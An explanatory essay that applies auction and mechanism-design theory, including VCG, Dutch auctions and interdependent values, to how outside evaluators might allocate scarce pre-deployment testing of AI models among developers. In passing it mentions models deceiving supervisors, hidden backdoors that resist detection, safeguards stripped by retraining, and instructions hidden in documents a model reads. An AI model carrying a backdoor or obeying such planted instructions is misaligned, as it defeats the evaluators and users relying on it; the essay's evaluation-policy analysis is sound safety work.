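# Allocating Pre-Deployment Evaluation Access Among AI Developers When Risk Information Is Costly

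## Evaluation access as a scarce resource

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities or failures before its developer releases it. Evaluators might check whether the model can break into computer networks, deceive the people who supervise it, or help a novice handle a pathogen. Developers run such tests themselves, and several of the largest also give outside evaluators access to unreleased models. Outside evaluators cannot test everything, so someone has to decide which models they test. The best guide to that decision is knowledge of each model's risk. Developers hold most of that knowledge, but they have to spend money to get it, and they choose privately how much to spend. Economists study such problems in mechanism design, the theory of rules that have to work even though the participants know things that the rule-maker does not.

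### Who evaluates, and what runs short

Governments do part of the outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards might hide.

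Independent evaluators, including the American non-profit METR and private firms such as Apollo Research and Irregular, work alongside the institutes. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes an arrangement in which a government institute and specialist contractors write a test together. The institute gains expertise it lacks but has to coordinate with the contractors.

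Expert time is the most obvious shortage. The US think tank IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year and CAISI's budget at about $15 million, enough for about 43 such employees if it paid for nothing else. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything that the US government's AI Action Plan asks of it. Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warns against overstretching them.

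Not all of this labour recurs with each model. A test suite, once written, can serve for years, and IFP expects CAISI to move engineers from writing tests to running them. But some of the work starts afresh every time. Evaluators have to find the prompts and tools that bring out a particular model's full abilities, and then read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. This is the labour that limits how many models an institute can take on. For a rough sense of scale, ten people working for twenty days at IFP's rate would cost about $280,000, before any computing. (The team size is an assumption, chosen for round numbers.)

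Some tests also need secure facilities and people with security clearance. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments and bring in evaluators from other agencies, as Edwards reports. Thurnherr and colleagues consider large-scale work with classified material difficult for private firms, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. They also caution against exaggerating this, since much of the work on biological risk requires no clearance. Where clearance is required, it further shrinks the pool of experts. In the UK, slow and restrictive vetting can keep specialists without a long history of residence from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

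IFP's budget for CAISI sets computing costs at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or about 7 per cent of the total, which looks low given AISI's recent results. AISI and Irregular gave models progressively larger budgets on private cyber tasks, which AISI measured in tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) and Irregular in turns. AISI reports that success rates rose substantially with the budget, and that newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. An evaluator that stops early may therefore pass a model whose dangerous abilities appear only with a larger budget, and the budget needed to avoid this mistake seems to grow as models improve. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive", the institute warned in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Falling prices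 per token reduce the cost of evaluations, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

The time between finishing a model and releasing it is also scarce. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. They argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window, however, can delay the release and occupies the developer's staff. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time, so that evaluators test a different version from the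 one the public gets.

With more money, evaluators can get computing quickly, but hiring experts takes longer, and the time before a release stays the same. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That should let AISI test more models in later years, but if three developers all plan to release next month, the supply of outside evaluation available to them is close to fixed.

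### Findings, evaluations and permission

A developer's own risk findings are distinct from an outside evaluation, and both are distinct from what the evaluation leads to, which may be legal permission to release the model or credibility with governments and customers. The findings are what the developer's staff learned by testing the model, often by red-teaming (attacking it on purpose to find failures). Any developer willing to pay can have such findings without queueing, but evaluators' capacity limits outside evaluations.

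In Britain and the United States, an evaluation does not give a developer permission to deploy a model. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the US government forced the model offline in 2026, and the test apparently had little effect on that decision. Britain's AISI has no direct regulatory powers either.

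Developers mostly gain credibility from outside evaluation. Companies use the results to show governments and the public that a model is safe enough to release, and Charnock and colleagues argue that such results persuade partly because the developer cannot pick out its best runs. The gain depends on the evaluator. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that a private evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy. The gain also depends on the result, since a developer whose model fails badly loses credibility.

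### One slot, several developers

In a simple version of the allocation problem, several developers each have a finished AI model awaiting release, and an outside evaluator has one evaluation slot, enough to test one model before release. Each model has a type, θ, which determines how much a slot for it is worth. A model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen might have a high θ, because an outside test could prevent a great deal of harm, while a minor update with no new abilities might have a low θ.

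At the start, nobody, including the developers, knows any model's θ, but everyone knows the probability of each value. The evaluator first announces its rule for assigning the slot, called a mechanism. Each developer then decides whether to learn its own θ exactly, at a cost c in staff time and computing. Next, each developer reports a type to the evaluator, truthfully or not. Finally, the mechanism uses the reports to choose a winner and, if it involves money, to set payments. Because the evaluator announces it before anyone investigates, the mechanism affects both what developers choose to find out and what they choose to report.

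Nobody outside a developer can see whether it spent c on investigating its model's risk. This is covert information acquisition, and it is close to what happens in practice. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator can learn from such a statement what a company concluded, but not how thoroughly it investigated. A company could honestly sign one after a month of red-teaming or after one quick benchmark. If the evaluator could observe the investigation, it could make it a condition of entry or pay for it.

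A slot's worth to one developer may or may not depend on what other developers find. Suppose one developer is about to release a protein-design model and another a voice-cloning system. Whether the protein model can design toxins has no bearing on whether the voice system can fool a bank's telephone checks. The developers then have private values, meaning that a slot's worth to each depends only on its own type, θ. If v is the slot's worth and θ is measured in the same units, then v₁ = θ₁ and v₂ = θ₂.

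Now suppose instead that both developers built their products on the same open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify. The first discovers that a little extra training strips out the safeguards. The second product probably has the same weakness, so a slot for it is worth more than its developer thought. Here the values are interdependent: one developer's type affects what a slot is worth to another. A simple form is

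v₁ = θ₁ + βθ₂ and v₂ = θ₂ + βθ₁,

where β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the neighbour's type matters. Private values are the case β = 0. At β = 1 the slot is worth θ₁ + θ₂ whoever gets it, the extreme case of pure common values.

### Two standards of efficiency

An allocation is ex post efficient if the slot goes to the model where it is worth most, given the information developers have. Suppose one of three developers has investigated its coding agent and found that it can break into corporate networks unaided, while the other two have not investigated their models. The slot should go to the coding agent if it is worth more there than it is on average for an unexamined model. This standard does not require developers to investigate. If none of the three had done so and their models were equally likely to be dangerous, drawing lots would be ex post efficient.

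Ex ante efficiency is more demanding because it counts the cost of acquiring information. A mechanism is ex ante efficient if the developers' decisions to investigate and the resulting allocation maximize the slot's expected value minus the developers' total spending on investigation.

The standards differ even with only two developers who have private values. Suppose a slot is worth 10 for a dangerous model and 2 for a safe one, and each model is independently as likely to be dangerous as safe. If neither developer investigates, the slot is worth 6 on average whoever gets it. If one investigates, it takes the slot when it finds that its model is dangerous, which makes the slot worth 10. Otherwise the slot goes to the other developer, whose unexamined model makes it worth 6 on average, so the overall average is 8. If both investigate, the slot is worth 10 unless both models are safe, which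 happens one time in four, so the average is again 8 (¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2).

The first investigation therefore adds 2 and the second adds nothing, because once one developer knows its own model is safe, the slot should go to the other model whatever a second investigation would find. Net of costs, zero, one and two investigations yield 6, 8 − c and 8 − 2c, so ex ante efficiency calls for one investigation if c is below 2 and none if c is above 2. In all three cases, the slot can still go to the right model given what developers know. A mechanism can therefore always be ex post efficient and still leave developers with too little information, or lead them to pay for a second investigation that doesn't change the allocation.

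The evaluator cannot order one developer to investigate and the other not to, because it cannot see whether either complied. To achieve both kinds of efficiency, it must rely on the rule for allocating the slot, which has to get developers to report honestly what they know and give them the right incentive to investigate. Giving the slot free of charge to whichever developer reports the most danger does neither. A developer that wants the slot will report danger whatever it knows, and it has no reason to pay c to investigate if it can claim a high θ without doing so. Charging for the slot may help, and the best-known way to set the charge is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, under which each participant pays for the loss it imposes on the others.

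### What the setup leaves out

The setup's largest omission is that a developer can use risk findings to fix its model. In the setup, information is useful only for deciding who gets the slot, which is why the second investigation in the example is worthless. A real developer that finds a dangerous capability can retrain the model, add safeguards or postpone the release, whether or not an outsider tests it. Suppose these repairs are worth r on average to the developer that investigates. Its net cost of investigating is then c − r, and if r exceeds c, it will investigate under any rule that does not penalize it for what it finds. The setup can account for part of this if c is read as the cost that remains after subtracting the developer's own benefit from repairs.

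Two complications remain after that adjustment. Repairs change θ, so a developer that finds and fixes a flaw may no longer need the slot it hoped to win by investigating. Much of the benefit of a repair also goes to people other than the developer, so a developer weighing only its own gains will investigate less than it should, even when the slot plays no part.

The same gap affects the value of a slot, which the setup equates with its value to the developer. A released model can also harm people other than its developer (third-party harm), so a test that would spare the public a large loss may be worth little to the developer. Some developers may even prefer to avoid an evaluation that could embarrass them, whereas every developer in the setup wants the slot.

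Slots also vary more than they do in the setup. A week of prompting a model differs from a month with full access to its internal workings, and Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can substitute for another. Hidden backdoors, for instance, are very hard to find by prompting alone, even for an evaluator with the complete training data. Expertise does not transfer freely between areas either. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists a cyber team separately from the team that assesses general capabilities, so an open week with one team may not help a developer who needs the other. Evaluators also miss dangerous capabilities or overstate them, whereas every slot in the setup delivers its full value. Checking results can reduce these errors, but it takes more of the same scarce expert time.

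## When a slot's value depends only on the developer's own information

With one slot, the VCG mechanism is a sealed-bid second-price auction. Each developer reports what the slot is worth to it without seeing the other reports. The evaluator gives the slot to the developer with the highest report and charges it the amount of the second-highest report. If the reports are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the developer that reported 0.9 gets the slot and pays 0.7, and the other two pay nothing.

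The price equals the loss that the winner imposes on the others. If the winner had not taken part, the slot would have gone to a model for which it was worth 0.7. The losers pay nothing because the slot would have gone to the same developer even if they had not taken part.

A developer's report affects whether it wins the slot but not what it pays if it wins. Suppose the slot is worth 0.6 to a developer. If the highest rival report is 0.7, the developer can win by reporting 0.8, but it pays 0.7 and loses 0.1. If the highest rival report is 0.5, reporting 0.4 forgoes a gain of 0.1. A truthful report wins exactly when winning is profitable, so no other report does better, whatever its rivals report. A developer that has not investigated should report the slot's average worth if it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average gains. If its type is equally likely to lie anywhere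 between 0 and 1, it reports 0.5.

With two identical slots and developers that want one each, the two highest reports win and both winners pay the third-highest. Slots often differ, however, since a cyber team cannot stand in for a biology team. The evaluator then looks for the assignment with the greatest total value. It charges each developer the total value the others could have had in that developer's absence, minus the total value they actually get. Suppose three developers report these values:

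| Developer | Cyber slot | Biology slot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The best assignment gives B the cyber slot and A the biology slot, for a total value of 1.4, even though A values the cyber slot more than B does. Without A, B and C would get a combined value of 1.2. With A present they get 0.8, so A pays the difference of 0.4 and gains 0.2 net. By the same calculation, B pays 0.7. If A exaggerated its value for the cyber slot enough to win it, A would pay 0.8 and gain only 0.1 net.

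### Why the private gain equals the social gain

The same pricing rule gives developers the right incentive to investigate. Let W be the total value of the assignment that the evaluator chooses, and let W₋ᵢ be the greatest total value the other developers could have had without developer i. Developer i receives something worth vᵢ to it, and the others receive W − vᵢ between them, so i pays W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ). Its payoff is

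vᵢ − [W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ)] = W − W₋ᵢ.

Developer i cannot influence W₋ᵢ, which depends only on what the others report. Anything it does that raises W by some amount therefore raises its own payoff by the same amount. If it investigates, its expected payoff changes by

E[W if i investigates] − E[W if i does not] − c,

where E means the average over all the types the developers might turn out to have. This is also the change in total value net of the cost of investigation, so the developer gains from investigating exactly when society does.

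In the earlier example with two developers, a slot was worth 10 for a dangerous model and 2 for a safe one, and the first investigation raised the slot's average value from 6 to 8. Under the VCG mechanism, if neither developer investigates, both report 6, and the winner pays 6 and gains nothing. If one investigates, half the time it finds that the slot is worth 10, wins at a price of 6 and gains 4. Its average gain is therefore 2, the same amount its investigation adds to the slot's average value.

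Stegeman (1996), in *Participation costs and efficient auctions*, proved that when a single object is sold to bidders with private and independent values, the second-price auction has an ex ante efficient equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, no participant gains by changing only its own choices.) The result covers both spending to learn the object's value to the bidder and spending to raise that value. A first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, may have no efficient equilibrium, even if the bidders are alike. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, extended the second-price result to every setting with private values, showing that the VCG mechanism is both ex ante and ex post efficient in those settings.

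The proof also holds when developers can choose how thoroughly to investigate. A developer choosing between a quick benchmark and a month of red-teaming weighs the same extra value against the same extra cost as a planner would.

It does not guarantee the best outcome, though. Suppose a planner has worked out which developers should investigate, and each developer expects the others to follow the plan. A developer that departs from it changes its own payoff and the total by the same amount, and no departure can raise the total, so the plan is an equilibrium. But a worse plan can also be an equilibrium if no single departure improves it. In the example with values of 10 and 2, suppose investigation costs developer A 0.5 and developer B 1.9. Only A should investigate, which yields 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. But if A expects B to investigate, A gains nothing by investigating too, and if B expects A not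 to investigate, B gains 2 at a cost of 1.9. B then investigates alone, which yields 8 − 1.9 = 6.1.

### A baseline with five developers

*Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions* (Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki, 2008) gives formulas for what each further investigation adds when identical bidders compete for one object. Suppose five developers have private values, their types are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and each investigation costs c = 0.05.

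If nobody investigates, the slot is worth 0.5 on average whoever gets it. One investigation changes the allocation only if the developer finds a type above 0.5. That happens half the time, and the type then exceeds 0.5 by 0.25 on average, so the investigation adds 0.125. Each later investigation has to beat both 0.5, the expected value of an unexamined model, and the highest type that anyone has already found. For the first four investigations the gain is

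E[max(θ − y, 0)],

where θ is the type the new investigator finds and y is the larger of 0.5 and the highest type found so far. The fifth investigation is slightly different because no other unexamined model remains. If the first four developers all find types below 0.5, the fifth would get the slot without investigating, so it can also gain by discovering that its own type is lower still.

| Developers that investigate | Gain from the last investigation | Average value of the slot | Value net of investigation costs |
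|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.0833 | 0.708 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.0573 | 0.766 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 0.0406 | 0.806 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.0271 | 0.833 | 0.583 |

A planner would stop after three investigations, since the third adds more than its cost of 0.05 and the fourth adds less. The net gain over no investigation is about 0.116. The developers also stop at three. A developer that investigates learns its type, wins the slot if that type is highest, and pays the next-highest report. When two others have investigated, a third expects to earn 0.0573 before the cost of investigating. A fourth would expect to earn only 0.0406, which is less than that cost.

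The third developer gains only about 0.007 after costs, so it may decide against red-teaming if it slightly overestimates the cost. Because the private and social gains are equal, society would also lose only about 0.007 from that mistake.

The equilibrium determines how many developers investigate but not which ones, and identical developers that decide separately may have no way to choose who will. Bergemann and colleagues also consider an equilibrium in which each bidder investigates with the same probability, which is about 0.64 in the baseline. On average 3.2 developers then investigate, but the number is exactly three only about a third of the time, and the net gain falls from 0.116 to 0.105. The evaluator could avoid this loss by naming three developers in advance. It could not check whether they complied, but each would want to investigate if it expected the others to follow the announcement.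 If costs differed between developers, the evaluator would need to know those costs to name the right three.

### Investigating one after another

In the baseline, all developers decide at the same time whether to investigate, which wastes money. If one finds a type of 0.95, further investigations are almost certainly pointless, but two others have already paid for theirs. A planner could instead have the developers investigate one at a time and stop once one finds a high enough type.

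The stopping point depends on what Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, call the strike price, the highest price at which a bidder sure of being able to buy at that price would still find it worthwhile to investigate. In the baseline, the strike price s solves (1 − s)²/2 = 0.05, so s is about 0.684. A planner should stop as soon as a developer finds a type above 0.684 and give it the slot. If four developers have investigated and none has found a type above 0.316, the planner should give the slot to the fifth without an investigation, because the fifth's type is unlikely to be below 0.316.

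With this rule, the developers carry out about 2.7 investigations on average, instead of the three in the simultaneous case. The slot goes to a model for which it is worth 0.80 on average. The value net of costs is 0.667, so the gain over no investigation rises from 0.116 to 0.167.

Sequential search can have a much larger advantage when high values are rare. In an example based on Kleinberg and colleagues, an object is worth 1,000 to one bidder in a thousand and nothing to the rest. There are many thousands of bidders, and each must spend 0.9 on investigating before it can take the object. Searching in turn yields about 100 after costs. The best simultaneous plan yields about 5, because it involves either many useless investigations or a high chance of missing the right bidder. An evaluator choosing among a handful of frontier developers is far from this extreme, and in the baseline the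 simultaneous plan still yields 92 per cent as much as sequential search.

Getting developers to investigate in the right order is harder than calculating that order, because the evaluator cannot see whether anyone has investigated. In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010), Bergemann and Välimäki proposed a suitable payment rule for participants who have independent private values and receive free information over time. The rule extends the VCG mechanism by paying each participant according to its marginal contribution, which is the difference between the total value with and without that participant. Gretschko and Simon showed in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism With Covert Information Acquisition* (2024) that the rule also works when participants must pay for information and nobody can observe whether they do.

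In the baseline, the evaluator asks one developer to investigate and report its type. If the report is above 0.684, that developer gets the slot. Otherwise, the evaluator records the report and asks the next developer. Suppose the first developer reports 0.9. Searching among the other four would have yielded an expected value of about 0.655 after costs, so the first developer pays 0.655 and keeps 0.245. If it had claimed 0.9 without investigating, it would have paid the same price for a slot worth 0.5 on average. The price therefore discourages both lying and pretending to have investigated.

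A developer may also cheat in more than one way, for instance by misreporting now and skipping an investigation later. In *A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Tian (2026) stresses that a designer must judge each false report together with the hidden actions that would become profitable after it. Gretschko and Simon rule out such combinations by working backwards from the last period.

Kleinberg and colleagues object that mechanisms like this one require the designer either to know in detail how likely each possible value is for every bidder, or to collect those probabilities from the bidders, who have little reason to report them truthfully. They expect nobody would use such a procedure in practice.

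They propose a descending-price (Dutch) auction, in which the price starts high and falls until someone claims the object. A bidder waits until the price is low enough to justify an investigation, then investigates knowing that it can claim the object at once if the result is good. In a sealed-bid auction, it might pay for an investigation and then lose to a rival with a higher value. The falling price also puts investigations in the right order, because bidders with the highest expectations find it worthwhile to investigate first.

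Gretschko and Simon measured how close the Dutch auction comes to the best possible mechanism. They assumed that bidders face equally large uncertainty about their values and the same moderate cost c of investigating them. The auction then loses at most c compared with the best mechanism, however many bidders there are. The loss arises because the last bidder investigates even when the planner would give it the object without an investigation. In the baseline, the planner would skip that last investigation only one time in a hundred.

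An English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, can lose as much as (n − 1)c with n bidders, or 0.2 in the baseline. The bidders with the lowest expectations have to decide first whether to stay in, so they investigate first. They may all have paid to investigate before the slot goes to a bidder that the planner would have asked first and chosen immediately.

Kleinberg and colleagues used models based on start-up acquisitions and on US timber auctions to estimate how much value different auction formats lose. Standard formats typically lost several per cent of the achievable value because investigation was badly coordinated. In a Dutch auction, stronger bidders hold out for lower prices than weaker ones, but this usually reduced the value by less than one per cent.

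Both analyses leave out the time that investigation takes. If red-teaming a model takes two weeks, five developers investigating in turn need up to ten weeks, and a Dutch auction would have to stop its clock for each investigation. Outside evaluators have sometimes had only a week with a model before its release, so the loss from delay could easily exceed the 0.05 that sequential search adds in the baseline. Sequential investigation seems better suited to slots that the evaluator allocates months ahead.

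### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested the theory more on people than on companies. In *Excess information acquisition in auctions*, Gretschko and Rajko (2015) ran what they describe as the first experiment on a standard model of bidders who can pay to learn their own values. Gretschko's doctoral thesis, *The failure of the revenue equivalence principle* (2012), contains an earlier version that details the design and results.

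The experiment had 120 participants, 30 in each of four versions, who played 20 rounds each. In every round, a participant bid against three computer bidders that always bid their true values. Each bidder's value was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units of experimental money, but participants knew their own value only if they paid for the information. The four versions combined an information price of 2 or 8 units with either a second-price auction or an English auction. Participants had to cover any losses in real money.

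A risk-neutral bidder in the second-price auction should buy the information at any price below about 3.4 units, so every participant should have bought it at 2 units and none at 8. The prediction for the English auction was also that nobody would buy at 8. Yet participants bought the information at that price in 59 per cent of the auctions in one format and 51 per cent in the other. In the second-price auction, a bidder who would otherwise have bid optimally wasted about 4.6 units on each such purchase. At a price of 2, participants bought too much information in the English auction and somewhat too little in the second-price auction.

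Participants also bought information too early. In the English auction with cheap information, a bidder should have waited until only one rival remained, because before then it ran no risk of winning at a bad price. Participants instead bought information when the auction price was, on average, only 2 units, almost as soon as the auction opened. In 97 per cent of these cases, at least two rivals were still bidding.

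Their bids departed from the theory too. Participants who did not buy information at 8 units should have bid 50, the average value. They bid 40.6 on average in the second-price auction and 36.7 in the English auction. Even among those who had bought the information, only a little over half of the bids in the second-price auction were within one unit of the bidder's true value. Some of the rest were too high and others too low.

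Gretschko attributes the results to regret. Bidders who don't know their own value may win and then learn that they overpaid, and fear of this leads them to spend more on information or to bid less without it. Risk aversion could explain the low bids but not the extra spending on information. The thesis also cites a related experiment by Davis, Katok and Kwasnica (2011), in which bidders had to buy information before they could take part and also bought more than the theory predicts.

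These results suggest that a correct incentive is not enough to produce correct investigation. It is less clear how far they apply to AI developers. A company that spends millions on testing can hire people to calculate what the information is worth, and it has more at stake than participants who earned €13.20 on average. Participants also overspent even though they bid against computers and did not have to guess how many others would investigate, which is the hardest part of the baseline for developers.

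### What the result needs

The efficiency result depends on payments. In the baseline with three investigators, the fee averages 0.59 for a slot worth 0.77 on average, so the evaluator receives most of the slot's value. Without the fee, a developer would no longer bear the loss it imposes on others, and its payoff would no longer rise and fall with the total payoff. Developers must also be able to afford the fee. A small company with a dangerous model and little cash may report less than a test is worth to it and lose the slot to a richer company with a safer model.

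The total in the proof includes only what slots are worth to developers. When a test would also prevent harm to third parties, a developer's gain still equals the gain to developers as a group but is less than the gain to society.

Developers' types must also be independent. They are not independent when two products share an open-weight model, as in the earlier example, because one developer's finding also changes the expected value of testing the other's product. The VCG price then no longer gives the investigating developer the full social value of what it finds.

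## When one developer's finding changes the value of another's slot

Suppose that all five developers in the baseline built their products on the same open-weight model, like the two developers in the earlier example, and that each uses a different method to attack it. One team retrains the model to remove its safeguards, while another hides instructions in documents that the model reads. Whether one attack succeeds doesn't help predict whether another will, so the developers' types remain independent. But a weakness found by one team raises the value of testing all five products, though perhaps by less for the other four, because each developer has altered the model differently. Products built on different models could be linked in the same way if their developers copied an architecture or bought the same training data, or if one method of attack works on many models.

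Economists often use oil leases to illustrate how one bidder's information can change another's valuation. Companies bidding for offshore leases in the United States pay for seismic surveys of the seabed. *Efficient Mechanisms with Information Acquisition* (Li, 2017) notes that a company may lower its own valuation after learning that a rival's estimate is lower. How strongly flaws in AI models are linked has to be measured and cannot be derived from auction theory, so any figure for it in an example is an assumption.

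Both Li and Bergemann and colleagues use a linear model, in which a slot is worth

vᵢ = θᵢ + α × (the sum of the other developers' types)

to developer i. The number α measures the strength of the link, as β did in the earlier example with two developers. If S is the sum of all the types, including i's own, the same value is

vᵢ = (1 − α)θᵢ + αS.

The slot yields αS whichever developer gets it. Only the remaining part, (1 − α)θᵢ, depends on which developer the evaluator chooses, and it shrinks as α grows.

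### A price that the winner cannot influence

Interdependence first creates a problem for the VCG price. Under private values, a developer could report what the slot was worth to it. With interdependent values, it doesn't know what the slot is worth, because that depends on what its rivals have found. *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction* points out that "bid your value" is then no longer a feasible strategy. The evaluator could instead ask each developer for its type and calculate everyone's value. But if it then charges the winner for the loss imposed on the others, the winner's own report affects the price.

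Suppose two developers, A and B, have types of 0.8 and 0.6, and α is 0.5. The slot is worth 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 to A and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 to B. If both report truthfully, A wins, pays 1.0 and gains 0.1. If A reports 0.62 instead, it still wins, but the evaluator calculates B's value as 0.91, so A pays 0.91 and gains 0.19. Since A cannot see B's report, it has to guess how far it can safely understate its type, and B faces the same problem. If they guess differently, the slot may go to the wrong model.

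Under the generalized VCG mechanism, the price does not depend on the winner's own report. The evaluator finds the lowest type at which the winner would still have won and charges what the slot would be worth to the winner at that type. In the example, A would have won with any type above 0.6. At 0.6, the slot would be worth 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 to A, so A pays 0.9 and gains 0.2. Reporting 0.62 or 0.99 instead of 0.8 would change neither the price nor the gain.

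With any number of developers, if y is the highest rival type, the winner pays y plus α times the sum of its rivals' types, and its gain is θᵢ − y. Only the developer with the highest type profits from winning, so no developer has a reason to overstate or understate its type. *A Generalized Vickrey Auction* extends the rule to several identical units by charging the winner of each unit what it would be worth to them at the lowest type that would still have won it. A developer that has not investigated still reports 0.5. Bergemann and colleagues show that in the linear model its average value is the same as if it knew its type to be 0.5, so the evaluator does not need to know who has investigated.

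Under private values, truthful reporting was a developer's best policy whatever its rivals did, but here it is best only if the developer expects them to be truthful too. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* that a false report by one bidder distorts the value that the evaluator calculates for every other bidder. Suppose A's type is 0.65 and B's is 0.3, but B reports 0.6. If A reports truthfully, it wins and pays 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for a slot worth 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8. When a developer does expect its rivals to be truthful, truth is its best policy whatever their types turn out to be, so it needs no estimate of how likely each type is.

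Truthful reporting is usually only one of many equilibria of the generalized VCG mechanism, and Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, show that most of the others are inefficient. They ask whether bidders could rule these out by reasoning alone. Each bidder would first discard any report that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. It would then discard reports that make sense only if its rivals use reports they have already discarded, and repeat this step until nothing more can be discarded. With two bidders, this process leads to the efficient outcome. With n bidders, where n is at least 3, it does so in the linear model only if α is below 1/(n − 1), which means that a bidder's own type must affect its value more than all its rivals' types combined. For five developers, the limit is 0.25. Above that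 limit, truthful reporting is still an equilibrium, but each developer has to trust the others to report truthfully.

The evaluator also has to know α. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, designed an auction that avoids this. In the two-bidder version, which Ciupan (2018), in *Efficient Auctions With Common Values*, summarises, each bidder submits a schedule stating what the object is worth to it for every value that it might have to the other. A can write such a schedule because it knows its own type. If the slot were worth 1.0 to B, for instance, then B's type would have to be 0.6, and the slot would be worth 1.1 to A. In the example the schedules are

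v_A = 0.6 + 0.5v_B and v_B = 0.45 + 0.5v_A.

Only the values 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B satisfy both schedules, so A wins. A pays the value at which B's schedule would give B the same value as A. Solving v = 0.45 + 0.5v gives 0.9, the same price as under the generalized VCG mechanism. But the bidders still have to know how their values depend on one another's types, and with three or more bidders, several sets of values may fit the schedules. If the bidders then fail to agree on one set, nobody gets the object.

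All of these mechanisms need α to be at most 1. This is the linear version of the single-crossing condition, which requires a developer's type to affect its own value at least as much as anyone else's. The condition could easily fail. Suppose a small company finds a flaw in the shared model, and a rival with a hundred times as many users has far more at stake. The more serious the flaw, the stronger the case for testing the rival's product, so the small company can win the slot only by playing the flaw down. Compensating the small company for giving up the slot when the flaw is serious wouldn't solve the problem. The slot is worth less to it when the flaw is mild, so a payment large enough to make it admit a serious flaw would also lead it to exaggerate a mild one.

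Eden and colleagues measure how much value is lost when the condition fails. If there is no limit on how much more one bidder's information can affect another bidder's value than its own, then in some cases no mechanism does better than choosing a winner at random. If the information affects another bidder's value at most c times as much as its own, a mechanism for two bidders can always secure at least 1/c of the highest possible value. In one of their examples about drilling rights, c is 1.5, so the guarantee is two-thirds.

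### Why developers investigate too much

When reports are honest and α is between 0 and 1, the generalized VCG mechanism always gives the slot to the model for which it is worth most. But it rewards developers too much for their findings.

Suppose developer i investigates and finds a type θᵢ above y, the best rival type, counting an unexamined model as 0.5. The finding is pivotal, meaning that it moves the slot from the rival to i. The developer gains θᵢ − y. Society gains the difference between what the slot is worth to i and what it would have been worth to the rival:

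[(1 − α)θᵢ + αS] − [(1 − α)y + αS] = (1 − α)(θᵢ − y).

If θᵢ is below y, the slot does not move and neither the developer nor society gains anything. (When every rival has already investigated, a developer can also gain by learning that its type is low, and the same factor of 1 − α applies.) At α = 0.5, a finding is worth twice as much to the developer as to society. As α approaches 1, society's gain approaches zero while the developer's stays the same.

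The missing amount, α(θᵢ − y), is a cost that the winner imposes but does not pay. When A's type is 0.8, the slot would have been worth 1.0 to B, but A pays only 0.9, the slot's value to B if A's type had been 0.6. The higher A's type, the more B loses by not having the slot. The evaluator could charge A for this loss only by raising the price with A's reported type, and A would then understate its type. The fixed price prevents this, but it also makes investigation too profitable.

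Bergemann and Välimäki showed in 2002 that when values are positively linked, a single bidder's incentive to acquire information is too strong, taking the other bidders' decisions as given. That left open what happens when all bidders decide at once, since one bidder's investigation might discourage others from investigating. Bergemann and colleagues answered this question for the linear model. As in the baseline, each further investigation is worth less to the developer that makes it, so developers keep investigating until the private gain falls below the cost. Since the social gain is lower than the private gain at every step, they never stop sooner than a planner would.

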